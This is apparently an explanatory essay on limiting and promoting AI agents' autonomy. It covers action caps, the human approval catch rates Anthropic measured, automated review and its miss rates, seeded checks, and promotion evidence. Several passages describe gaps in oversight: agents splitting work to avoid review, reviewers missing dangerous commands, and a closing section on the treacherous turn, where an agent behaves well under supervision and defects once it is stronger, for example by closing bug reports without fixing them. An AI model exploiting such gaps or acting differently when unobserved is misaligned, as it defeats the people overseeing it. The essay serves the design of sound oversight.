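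An agent can also stay under a limit by dividing its work. The shop allows ten merges a day of up to 20 lines each, so the coding agent can change 200 lines a day, or 1,000 in a working week, without asking anyone. An agent may start to work in small pieces without intending to avoid review, because it has learned that small changes go through and large ones wait for approval. The shop could count the lines changed in each part of the code over a week and require a person's approval once the total for any part passes 300.

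Bernstein's *Merge-gate stack* describes a burst of automatic merges that broke the main branch of Bernstein's own repository, although each change looked acceptable on its own. Some checks weren't mandatory, and with six pull requests in progress at once, each cancelled the others' test runs. The passing results were for versions of the code that nobody merged. After the first bad merge, the system kept merging changes on top of the broken code. The remedy included a queue that handles at most five pull requests at a time and tests the combined result, and a guard that fails new pull requests while the main branch is failing.

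Agents that share a budget need a single counter. If five support agents can each refund $1,000 a day, together they can refund $5,000. A shared limit of $1,000 holds only if the counter includes payments still in progress. Suppose the agents have refunded $960, and two of them check the counter at the same moment. Both see that $40 is left, both issue a $40 refund, and the total is $1,040. If 50 agents did the same, the total could reach $2,960. The system should reserve the money before each payment and release it if the payment fails.

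When an agent starts a helper, the helper's spending should also count toward the agent's own limit. Otherwise, an agent that has used up its budget could keep spending without limit by starting helpers with new budgets.

### When one action is too many

Caps, like small steps in autonomy, can't help when the first loss is already unacceptable. An agent limited to one deletion a day can use that deletion to erase the whole customer database.

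The loss per action is then so large that the other two numbers in the formula hardly matter. The shop has to reduce the loss itself or take away the permission. It could let the agent delete at most ten customer records at a time, which makes the worst single deletion much smaller. For an action that can't be divided, such as closing the shop's bank account, the only useful cap is zero, and a person does it when needed.

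Disclosure is harder to notice because it can look like routine work. A cap of one email a day limits how often an agent can disclose data, but that one email could still send the whole customer list to a stranger. To make the worst email less harmful, the shop could limit each message to one recipient, the customer in the support request, and keep the agent from exporting more than one customer's data.

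### Matching the cap to the reviewers

A cap can also keep an agent from producing more than people can check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

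The company reached its goal in the tenth month. It then had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

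The change looks larger in absolute numbers. If the company had started with 1,000 pull requests a month, people would have skipped about 110 of them at first and about 990 once the monthly total reached 3,100. The number with a written comment would have risen from 390 to about 650, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. Each person therefore did hardly any more careful review, even though their load doubled. He et al. also found that the typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month while approving twice as many pull requests without comment.

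For the shop, this suggests a simple way to set a cap:

changes per day = reviewing time ÷ (time per change × share of changes read).

If the lead engineer has an hour a day and needs ten minutes for each change, she can read six properly. At level 3, where she must approve everything, the shop's cap of ten is too high. Either four changes wait each day or she reads all ten and spends only six minutes on each. At level 4, if she reads a quarter of the small merges afterwards, the same hour covers 24 a day. The shop may still want to keep the cap at ten to limit the damage an unsupervised agent could do, and it should use whichever limit is lower.

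A good argument against capping by reviewers' time is that it can rule out a lot of work. If the company had kept the share of pull requests with written comments at 39%, and its reviewers had written no more comments than they did, it would have had to stop at about 1.7 times its original volume instead of 3.1, giving up almost half of the pull requests it had by the end. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. The company may have been right to accept less review.

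But undone changes are a coarse measure of quality. They miss undiscovered security holes and code that becomes hard to maintain, and He and colleagues say they can't rule out such problems. They didn't test caps, and they studied only one company, which was unusually well placed to use AI. They advise setting targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance which changes can go without human review. A cap enforces that decision when the volume of changes rises. It also keeps the supervised record useful for deciding on promotion, since approvals from people who had no time to read the changes aren't evidence that an agent should be promoted.

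The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so by April 2026 Bernstein's 30-line limit would have stopped more than half of all pull requests. A team with a diff limit must either accept that most work will need approval or have its agents work in smaller pieces, which then need a limit on their total.

### Evidence from automated trading

Stock trading provides a well-documented case of software acting faster than people could stop it. Knight Capital, an American broker, used a program to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, set out what went wrong on 1 August 2012 in the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013):

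1. The program contained old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, engineers moved the part that counted how many shares it had already bought or sold, and nobody retested it.
2. In July 2012, Knight installed new code on the program's eight servers. The new code reused a yes/no setting that had once activated the old code.
3. A technician missed one server, and Knight had no rule that a second person should check.
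4. On 1 August, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and started the old code, which kept sending orders because it couldn't tell when it had finished.

In 45 minutes, the program turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million. The average loss was about $115 per trade, not much more than one of the shop's refunds. The total was so large because the program made about 1,500 trades a second. The mistake was also small, since the new code worked correctly on the other seven servers.

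Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but nothing blocked new orders when the account exceeded it. The monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, so people had to watch it, and they had to know the limits already because it didn't show them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about the error, but nobody acted on them. When the market opened, senior staff saw the position growing but couldn't quickly tell where it came from.

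Knight's unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion. At that average pace, they would have passed $2 million in under a second. If an automatic block had stopped them there and the loss had been the same share of the position, Knight would have lost about $140,000. This is a rough estimate, and a strict block could also have stopped legitimate trades, because the account held other positions. Even a limit that was far too loose, such as $100 million, would have prevented most of the loss if the software had enforced it.

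US law already required such a block. The SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010) made brokers adopt controls that limit their financial exposure. As adopted, the rule requires these controls to reject orders that would take a customer or the whole firm over a preset total. Totals matter because a thousand acceptable orders can add up to an unacceptable position, and the same is true of an agent's actions. Knight's limits for its trading groups also left out orders still waiting in the market, the same error as a refund counter that ignores payments in progress. The broker must have direct and exclusive control of its safeguards, so a customer's trading program can't set its own limits.

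The rule doesn't set the totals. According to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, SEC staff left the amount to each firm's reasonable business judgment. A firm could therefore formally comply with a limit too high to be useful, although the rule also requires regular reviews and an annual certification by the chief executive. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

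The case is strong evidence that a limit nobody enforces can fail when it is needed, but weaker evidence that enforced limits work, because it covers only one firm, with no comparison to similar firms that had working blocks. Knight's program was also much simpler than an AI agent. It repeated one action, which is easy to catch by tracking a total, while an agent might do harm through 20 different actions that no single counter covers.

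The case for capping AI agents' actions still rests mostly on arithmetic. GitHub, Circle, Coinbase and Bernstein document their settings but don't measure how much harm the limits prevent, and He and colleagues studied reviewers' workload without testing a cap. An operator could collect some evidence with little effort by logging every action that a cap blocks and having someone judge later whether it would have done harm. If the shop's refund limit blocked 100 refunds in a year and 95 of them were legitimate, the shop would know that the limit had inconvenienced legitimate customers 95 times and stopped five bad refunds worth at most $250. It still wouldn't know how much the limit would save in the rare week when the agent goes badly wrong.

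## What approval catches, and what happens when people stop giving it

At the lower levels of an autonomy ladder, people check what the agent does, and promotion gates use the results as evidence. The safety of these levels and the quality of the evidence both depend on how many bad actions the reviewers notice. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, measured this in 2026 and found that people noticed about one in seven bad actions.

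Anthropic's August 2026 post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes the experiment. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not for what. An **approval prompt** asks a person to allow one specific action before it runs. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

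The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its **automated review**, a second model that allows or blocks the agent's actions in place of a person. It blocked 937, or 89%. The published counts are enough to fill in the overlap:

| | Automated review blocked | Automated review allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
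| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Someone who clicks through prompts is a poor backup for an automated reviewer. Requiring approval from both the testers and automated review would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than automated review alone. The testers blocked 15% of the commands that automated review caught but only 5% of those it missed, where they would have been most useful.

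Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the rate for automated review stayed level. This decline is usually called **approval fatigue**, but fatigue can't be the main problem, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt, so part of the decline may reflect differences between testers with short and long sessions.

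Anthropic was testing its own product, in a post that justified making automated review the default. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose. A developer might look harder at a command that could delete a year of her work, or she might be more used to clicking "approve" than the testers were. A gap of 75 percentage points is probably too large for these problems to explain away, but the 13.6% figure could differ for other people and settings.

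### When people catch more

People did much better in Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an independent study with 113 participants from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve or deny each action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

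Several differences could explain the gap. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, with the recipient or the amount of money. Seven of 18 actions were overreaching, so Yan's participants soon had reason to be suspicious, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. Yan's participants also finished in about 11 minutes on average. Yan didn't vary these features separately, so the study can't show which mattered most. An approval in the study also isn't always a mistake, since someone may understand what a lounge pass is and want one.

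For a second group in the same study, a model allowed eight of the 18 actions and sent the other ten to the participants, including all seven that overreached. These participants blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, no better than the people who had to answer all 18 prompts.

A third group wrote standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, marking each one "allow", "ask" or "never". This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who approved every action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions they saw. Yan recruited some extra participants for this group alone, which weakens the comparison, but the result gives reason to doubt that fewer prompts make people read each one more carefully.

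### Plans get more scrutiny than commands

Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts for single actions, according to Anthropic. That doesn't prove they are careless, because if 99 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which shows that people read the plans, though some of those rejections must be matters of taste, such as a preference for a different library.

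One likely reason is that a plan gives people more information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares how agents ask for approval and finds that plans and diffs are the most informative. Most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that in 31 of the 290 problem reports it analyses, the prompt gave the user too little information. In its example, an agent asks to run setup.py. The request looks routine, but the script could do anything, and the prompt doesn't show what it does.

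*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends approval prompts that restate the user's request, apply to one exact action, state its combined consequences and make claims the user can check. The shop's agent once proposed a one-line change to a database rule that would have exposed every customer's orders. A user would be much more likely to refuse a prompt that read "after this change, any customer can read any other customer's orders" than one that showed only the line of code.

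Approving a plan still leaves most of the details to the agent. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions on how to carry out the work, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). The agent may follow a sensible plan and still run a destructive command while carrying it out.

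People may also defer to an agent whose reasoning they have considered. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports an Anthropic experiment from October 2026 in which 50 experienced analysts worked with Claude Code on four choices of method. Each choice had two reasonable options, and the researchers had secretly told the agent to argue for one of them, picked at random. The analysts followed the agent's preference 86% of the time, where 50% would have meant no influence. Analysts who had already stated a view switched in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed.

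The experiment means that an approved plan is partly evidence of how well the agent argues. It doesn't measure how many errors the analysts would have missed, because both options were reasonable and agreeing with the AI wasn't a mistake. UA.News' *Analysts chose AI's position in 86% of cases* also notes that the experiment covered a single task.

### How users promote their own agents

A Claude Code user can give the agent more autonomy by changing a setting, with no gate to pass. In February, when the default still required manual approval, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared users by experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in about 20% of their sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who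 had used it around ten times. A turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and the point where it stops.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users also interrupt more, which they would have little reason to do if they had stopped paying attention. Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

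The figures are also consistent with users paying less attention. Someone who approves every action can redirect the agent at the next prompt, so when the prompts disappear, interruptions should rise even if the person watches no more closely. The reasons for interrupting aren't very reassuring either, because although the user supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a user can sometimes notice without reading its work. People who reach 750 sessions within five months are also unusual, and may have worked this way from the start.

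Even attentive monitoring won't stop a deletion that takes half a second, whereas approval comes before the action. Each user message set off about ten actions on average, so an interruption in 9% of turns is roughly one for every 110 actions. This may be enough to keep a project going in the right direction. The monitoring explanation is therefore fairly convincing for work that people can correct afterwards, but not for permanent actions.

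By June 2026, many users had removed approvals more thoroughly than the auto-approval figures suggest. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without asking. It also found that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow any script in a language such as Python, which gives the agent nearly as much freedom. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule, so between about 24% and 48% of users had effectively given the agent free use of the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

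A user who allows all Python scripts probably wanted to stop approving the same test repeatedly. In the shop's terms, she has promoted the agent from "act after approval" to something close to "merge freely", without a supervised record or a signature, and the rule has no expiry date. Of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 involved automatic approval. These reports don't show how often automatic approval fails, because nobody counted the sessions that went well. A plausible explanation is that some users accept the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

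Inc. Russia, describing Anthropic's study of its own workforce, reports that even a non-technical employee would need half the working day to read everything their agents produce. The agents spent 80% of session time waiting for a person to answer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a safeguard that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. The second may be no safer, because each routine request uses up attention the reviewer will need for a dangerous one. This argument comes from a model of reviewers, without human subjects, though Anthropic's decline from 17% to 5% is at least consistent with it.

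### Automated review in place of a person

Anthropic introduced automated review in Claude Code in March 2026 and called it auto mode. It works roughly as follows, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*:

1. The agent may read files and edit those inside the project folder without review.
2. Other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the reviewing model. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something.
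3. A quick check answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model considers the action again, this time reasoning step by step.
4. If the model still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, it stops.

In the March tests, the system blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 8% to 30%. The second, careful check cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it let through some dangerous actions that the quick check had caught.

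In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's history. Anthropic considers a 17% miss rate a big improvement for people who would otherwise skip all permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who carefully approve each action. It recommended in March and again in August that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

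The August test used clearly dangerous commands, so its 11% miss rate doesn't show progress since March. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the system with artificial attacks. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the system, but Anthropic had already seen some of those attacks. On a set Anthropic had never seen, the strengthened system caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

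The return to manual approval is a small demotion rule with a sensible threshold. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would happen about once in 16 million sets of three actions, so a run of blocks usually means that something is wrong or that the agent keeps trying the same thing. The weakness is that the decision then goes to a person who may have stopped reading prompts hours ago. A sudden interruption could make her more careful than the testers were, but Anthropic didn't test that.

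Anthropic also compared manual approval with automated review in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant roughly deleting rows from a live database, or worse. Of the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review.

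This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, and they may have kept manual approval for risky work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. If those systems flagged 160 sessions under manual approval and 420 under automated review, and ten in each group were harmful, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Anthropic's figures don't rule this out. Still, the result agrees with the experiment, and it comes from real work.

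Automated review also has trouble with commands whose effects depend on other files. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a standard command that deletes old build files and recompiles a program. In one project it removes only temporary files, but in another that has different build instructions, it also deletes the source code and its history. The command is identical in both, so neither a person nor a model can tell the cases apart by reading it.

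Wu and colleagues' remedy, Caper, runs each command in a sealed container with no network access and gives a reviewing model a short report of what changed. The container keeps the changes if the model approves them and otherwise returns to its earlier state. Their harder test pairs each of 102 dangerous tasks with a safe one that uses the same command. The agent did harm in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems, and Caper blocked 1.0% of the safe tasks. Wu and colleagues built this test themselves. They also ran auto mode with a different reviewing model, so their results don't measure the product Anthropic ships. Caper works only for effects inside the container, so the shop could use it to preview a database change but not an email.

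Auto mode spread quickly anyway. In March, administrators could turn it on for Team plans, Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) reported. From 14 August, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and Team plans started in auto mode unless someone had chosen otherwise. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow on the Pro, Max and Team plans. By 12 November, interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan started in auto mode by default, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), although scripted runs and a configuration for health data still started with manual approval.

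A few actions still need a person's approval. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, no mode automatically approves recognised deletions of critical folders, though users who skip all other checks can also turn off the prompt for these deletions.

Anthropic changed the default for one group of plans at a time, based on product tests. A new user's first session therefore starts at an autonomy level that earlier users had to choose, regardless of how the agent has performed in that user's project. The change is probably an improvement for people who were already approving prompts without reading them. Developers who used to read every prompt lose the most if they don't notice the new default.

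### How missed errors distort the record

A supervised record contains only the errors that somebody noticed. If an agent's true error rate is *p* and people catch a share *d* of its errors, the record shows a rate of

*p* × *d*.

If an agent gets 5% of its changes wrong and reviewers catch 13.6% of those errors, they will find errors in only about 0.7% of its changes (0.05 × 0.136). A promotion gate that relies on their reviews would therefore greatly underestimate the agent's error rate. In this table, the middle columns describe an agent with a true error rate of 5%, and the last column gives the number of clean cases needed to rule out a 2% failure rate with 95% confidence.

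| Share of errors caught | Rate in the record | Chance of at most two recorded errors in 200 | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 0.2% | 149 |
| 60% | 3% | 6% | 249 |
| 13.6% | 0.7% | 84% | 1,100 |
| 5% | 0.25% | 99% | 2,995 |

If reviewers noticed every error, this agent would almost never pass the shop's gate, but if they missed errors as often as Anthropic's testers did, it would pass five times out of six. At ten changes a day, a gate that made up for the missed errors would take 110 working days instead of 15.

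The shop's gate counts merges that someone had to undo, so a mistake the reviewer misses can still enter the record when the checkout page breaks. The relevant figure is therefore the share of mistakes that people discover by any route before the promotion decision. The 13.6% figure also comes from dangerous commands in one-line prompts. An engineer reading a diff might catch more errors, or fewer if they are subtle, so the shop shouldn't assume a figure it hasn't measured.

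An agent can also seem to improve when its reviewer pays less attention. Suppose the agent's error rate stays at 5%, but the reviewer goes from catching 17% of errors to catching 5%. The recorded error rate then drops from 0.85% to 0.25%. Under a gate that requires a falling correction rate, such as Weber and Taneja's, this would count as progress. Anthropic saw attention decline within single sessions, but it is unknown whether the decline also builds up over weeks.

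Reviewers also reject good work, which makes it harder to tell accurate agents from inaccurate ones. Suppose reviewers catch 13.6% of errors and also reject 2% of correct changes because they dislike the style. An agent that is wrong 1% of the time then has a rejection rate of 2.1%, and one that is wrong 5% of the time has a rate of 2.6%. Telling the two apart would take a very long record. Logging the reason for each rejection would help more than collecting a longer record.

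Automated review doesn't solve this problem for a coding agent. It may catch 89% of clearly dangerous commands, but edits inside the project folder skip it, and it isn't meant to check whether a sales-tax calculation is right. A long record without blocked actions is therefore evidence that the agent stays within its permissions, but very little evidence that its code works.

### Seeded checks

People who supervise a system that is nearly always right tend to check it less carefully than they should, a tendency researchers call **automation complacency**. A Drexel University professor told Inc. Russia that this happens because, after a system has worked reliably for months, the employee learns that checking rarely changes anything.

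In the standard review of the subject, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both beginners and experts, mostly when other tasks competed for their attention. They concluded that practice alone doesn't overcome it. An engineer who approves an agent's changes between her own tasks has the same competing demands on her attention. Telling her to be more careful is unlikely to be enough, so her team has to find out how many of the agent's mistakes she catches.

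An organization can test its reviewers with **seeded checks**, which are known errors mixed into a reviewer's normal queue. Anthropic's experiment was a seeded check with one error per person. AWS's made-up cases test the agent instead of the reviewer, so an organization may want both.

Suppose the shop adds 20 faulty changes to the 200 real ones the engineer reviews in a month, and she catches 16, for an estimated catch rate of 80%. If the agent's recorded error rate is 1%, the best estimate of its true rate is 1% ÷ 0.8, or 1.25%. But because 20 is a small sample, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. A cautious shop would divide by 0.56 and assume that the agent is wrong about 1.8% of the time. At ten minutes per change, reviewing the added changes would take the engineer a little over three hours a month.

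The estimate can mislead if the seeds are all obvious. The engineer may catch every command to delete the whole repository and still miss a wrong access rule. The shop can build better seeds from its own past mistakes, and use more of them for the kinds of change it is considering letting the agent make alone. Some should come late in the day, when her catch rate may be lowest.

The seeds also have to be harmless, as Anthropic's were. The shop could have its merge system discard any seeded change after the engineer decides. It also has to keep the seeds out of the agent's record, or 20 errors the agent didn't make will count against it.

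Seeding may change the catch rate it is meant to measure. If 5% of the real changes are wrong, adding 20 faulty ones raises the share of bad changes in the queue to about 14%, and an engineer who keeps finding errors has more reason to look for them. This is good for safety while it lasts, but a catch rate measured during a month of heavy seeding may not hold once the seeding stops. Adding a few seeds every week, for as long as the shop relies on her approvals, would be better than running one big test before a promotion. Neither Anthropic nor Yan tested whether seeding makes people catch more real errors, so the case for seeding rests on its use in measuring the catch rate.

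A team can also estimate how many errors reviewers miss without planting any, by having two people review the same changes separately. Suppose one finds ten errors, the other finds eight, and four are the same. The second person caught 40% of the first person's errors. If they also caught about 40% of all errors, their eight suggest a total of 20, of which the two together missed six. Anthropic's experiment allows a rough test of this method because the true total was known. Automated review caught 137 of the 143 commands that testers blocked, or 96%, which suggests a total of 978 dangerous commands. The real total was 1,053. The estimate was too low because the testers mostly caught commands that automated review also caught, so a team should treat its own estimate as a minimum.

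The shop could also have the promotion gate count approvals only from weeks in which the reviewer caught enough of the seeds, say 70% of the latest 20. If she falls below that, the agent stays at its current level and new approvals don't count towards its record until she has fewer changes to read or better information about each one. This slows promotion for an agent that may have done nothing wrong, but the excluded approvals were almost worthless as evidence.

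## Whether a good supervised record justifies wider authority

The shop's coding agent has made 200 approved merges, engineers have undone only two of them, and the lead engineer is about to sign the promotion to level 4. The case for promoting it, like the case for any autonomy ladder, rests on five premises:

1. The supervised record shows how often the agent really makes mistakes.
2. The work at the next level resembles the work it has already done.
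3. The agent stays the same.
4. It behaves the same when nobody is watching and when more is at stake.
5. People will notice its mistakes at the next level and contain them.

If each of the five premises independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 59%. But a promotion doesn't always need all five. If the worst mistake at the next level costs $50 and someone notices it the same day, the shop can reasonably promote the agent despite doubts about everything else. When mistakes are expensive, much more depends on whether the new work resembles the old and whether the agent behaves the same when no one is watching.

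### What the record measures

A supervised record is better evidence than a test score from the agent's developer, because it comes from work on the deploying organization's own code and bugs. Longer trials can reduce the problem of small samples, and seeded checks can reduce the problem of missed errors.

The record also measures the agent and its supervisor together. The engineer chooses which bugs to hand over, and she may mention the right file or stop the agent when it starts on the wrong one. Suppose she gave a hint in 30 of the 200 changes, none of them among the two that engineers undid. Without hints, all 30 might have failed, so the agent's failure rate at level 4, where nobody will give hints, could be as high as 16% instead of 1%. The shop can deal with this by logging hints and counting a change as clean only if the engineer did nothing except read and approve it.

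### Whether the new work resembles the old

Civil aviation offers a precedent for widening operation in small steps. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that certifying a type of airliner requires enough confidence to fly a small fleet for perhaps the first six months, and that experience from those months then supports flying a larger fleet for the next six.

Bishop and colleagues calculate how far such a record stretches. The operator first states how confident it is, before any operation, that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. The method then makes the least favourable assumption about everything else. To be 95% confident of no mishap in the next stretch of work, the operator can go this far:

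| Confidence at the start that there is no dangerous fault | Further cases allowed for every 100 clean ones |
|---|---|
| 7% | 4 |
| 50% | 20 |
| 82% | 100 |
| 92% | 500 |

A good record therefore counts for much more when there were already good reasons to trust the system. Bishop and colleagues think high starting confidence is plausible for a simple safety monitor in a mine or factory, but generally not for the complex, learned software that drives a car. A coding agent is surely more like the driving software, so the shop belongs near the top of the table.

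The allowance is also counted in cases, and promotion often means the agent handles more of them each day. If 200 clean merges justified 200 more, the agent would use up the new 200 in 20 working days at ten merges a day, but in only four days at fifty.

All of this assumes that future cases come from the same mix as past ones. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer driving to predict winter driving, and point out that a single test car can't sample every region where the fleet will operate. Promotion can easily change the mix. Suppose 190 of the shop's 200 small changes were library updates, with no failures, and the other ten were fixes to the code that calculates delivery costs, two of which engineers undid. The overall failure rate is 1%, which passes the gate. Once nobody has to approve the agent's work, colleagues may hand it more of the awkward jobs. If half its changes are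 then of the harder kind, the expected failure rate is

0.5 × 0% + 0.5 × 20% = 10%.

Even that is uncertain, since two failures in ten are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

An agent with wider authority may also be given longer jobs. AI models are still uneven across tasks and less reliable on projects with many steps, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*. An engineer who checks every step can correct a mistake before the agent builds on it. Without her, even rare mistakes add up over a long job, and later steps may depend on them. An excellent record on individually approved steps can therefore be weak evidence of how reliably the agent will complete whole jobs unsupervised.

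Throwing away the record whenever the work changes would be wasteful, though. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues criticise the habit of either reusing old evidence in full or discarding it. In their example of a car that moves from winter to summer driving, the 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous is based on the drop in the share of difficult scenarios, from 14% in winter to 9% in summer. The shop could likewise compare the share of difficult changes in the record with the share in the work it plans to hand over. If the share is rising, the shop has no basis for claiming that the new work is no worse.

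It is better to change the work and the supervision at different times. The shop could assign delivery-cost fixes while an engineer still approves every merge, and stop requiring approval only for kinds of change that have a record of their own. The unsupervised work would then resemble the supervised work by design, and the shop wouldn't have to assume that it did. Rare situations are still a problem, because a record of merges from March doesn't cover the busiest shopping day of the year. The shop could return the agent to level 3 on such days.

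### Whether it is still the same agent

A human employee who handles 200 refunds well may get bored or take another job. A software agent stays much the same for a while if the shop keeps the same model version, prompt and tools, but the shop has to re-test it when any of these changes.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses the same mathematics for a new version of a self-driving car as for a move to a new city. The assessor states how confident they are that the new situation is no worse than the old one, and the method gives the number of further miles the car must drive without a death. That confidence is harder to justify for a new version. Weather and traffic statistics can help show that one city is easier than another, but a supplier's claim that its new model is better on average doesn't show that the model is no worse at the shop's merges. Bishop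 and colleagues warn that repairs to machine-learning systems may just make the failure rate fluctuate.

An agent can also change its own surroundings. Bishop and colleagues expect traffic to change, possibly for the better, as self-driving cars become more common. After a year at level 4, the shop's agent will have written much of the code. The engineers may then know the code less well than they used to and be less likely to catch the agent's mistakes, even if the agent itself hasn't changed.

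### The treacherous turn

Nobody can directly check how an agent behaves unobserved, but there is good reason to expect it to behave as it does under supervision. An agent's output depends on its input, so it can't systematically treat supervised and unsupervised jobs differently if they look identical to it. Supervised behaviour is a misleading guide to unsupervised behaviour only if the agent can tell the two kinds of job apart and something makes it act differently when it does.

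The first condition is easy to meet. An agent has to wait for approval at level 3 but not at level 4, so it can often tell from its instructions or tools that its level has changed.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) describes a scenario in which a good supervised record misleads people. Driverless vehicles and military robots cause occasional accidents, which investigators trace to errors of judgment. Smarter systems make fewer errors, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more capable system in a sandbox, where it cooperates and shows good judgment, and they release it. Once it is strong enough, the system stops cooperating and pursues its own aims, which Bostrom calls a **treacherous turn**. The good test results don't count against this possibility, because an AI that was waiting until it was strong enough would produce them too.

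*Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the AI alignment research website Alignment Forum, explains why an agent's strength matters. A weak agent may do best by cooperating and trading with others, while a strong one can take what it wants and resist being shut down. On an autonomy ladder, the operator provides some of that strength. A promotion can give the shop's agent more power over the shop overnight, even if the agent is no smarter than before.

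The treacherous turn can happen without a plan to deceive anyone. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being useful, and it gets better at it. Then it works out that it could implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. On a smaller scale, an agent whose goal is to reduce the number of open bug reports will propose fixes if that is all it can do. Given permission to manage the reports, it may close them without fixing the bugs. Its earlier record was honest, but it dates from when the agent couldn't close reports.

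### When an agent gains by waiting

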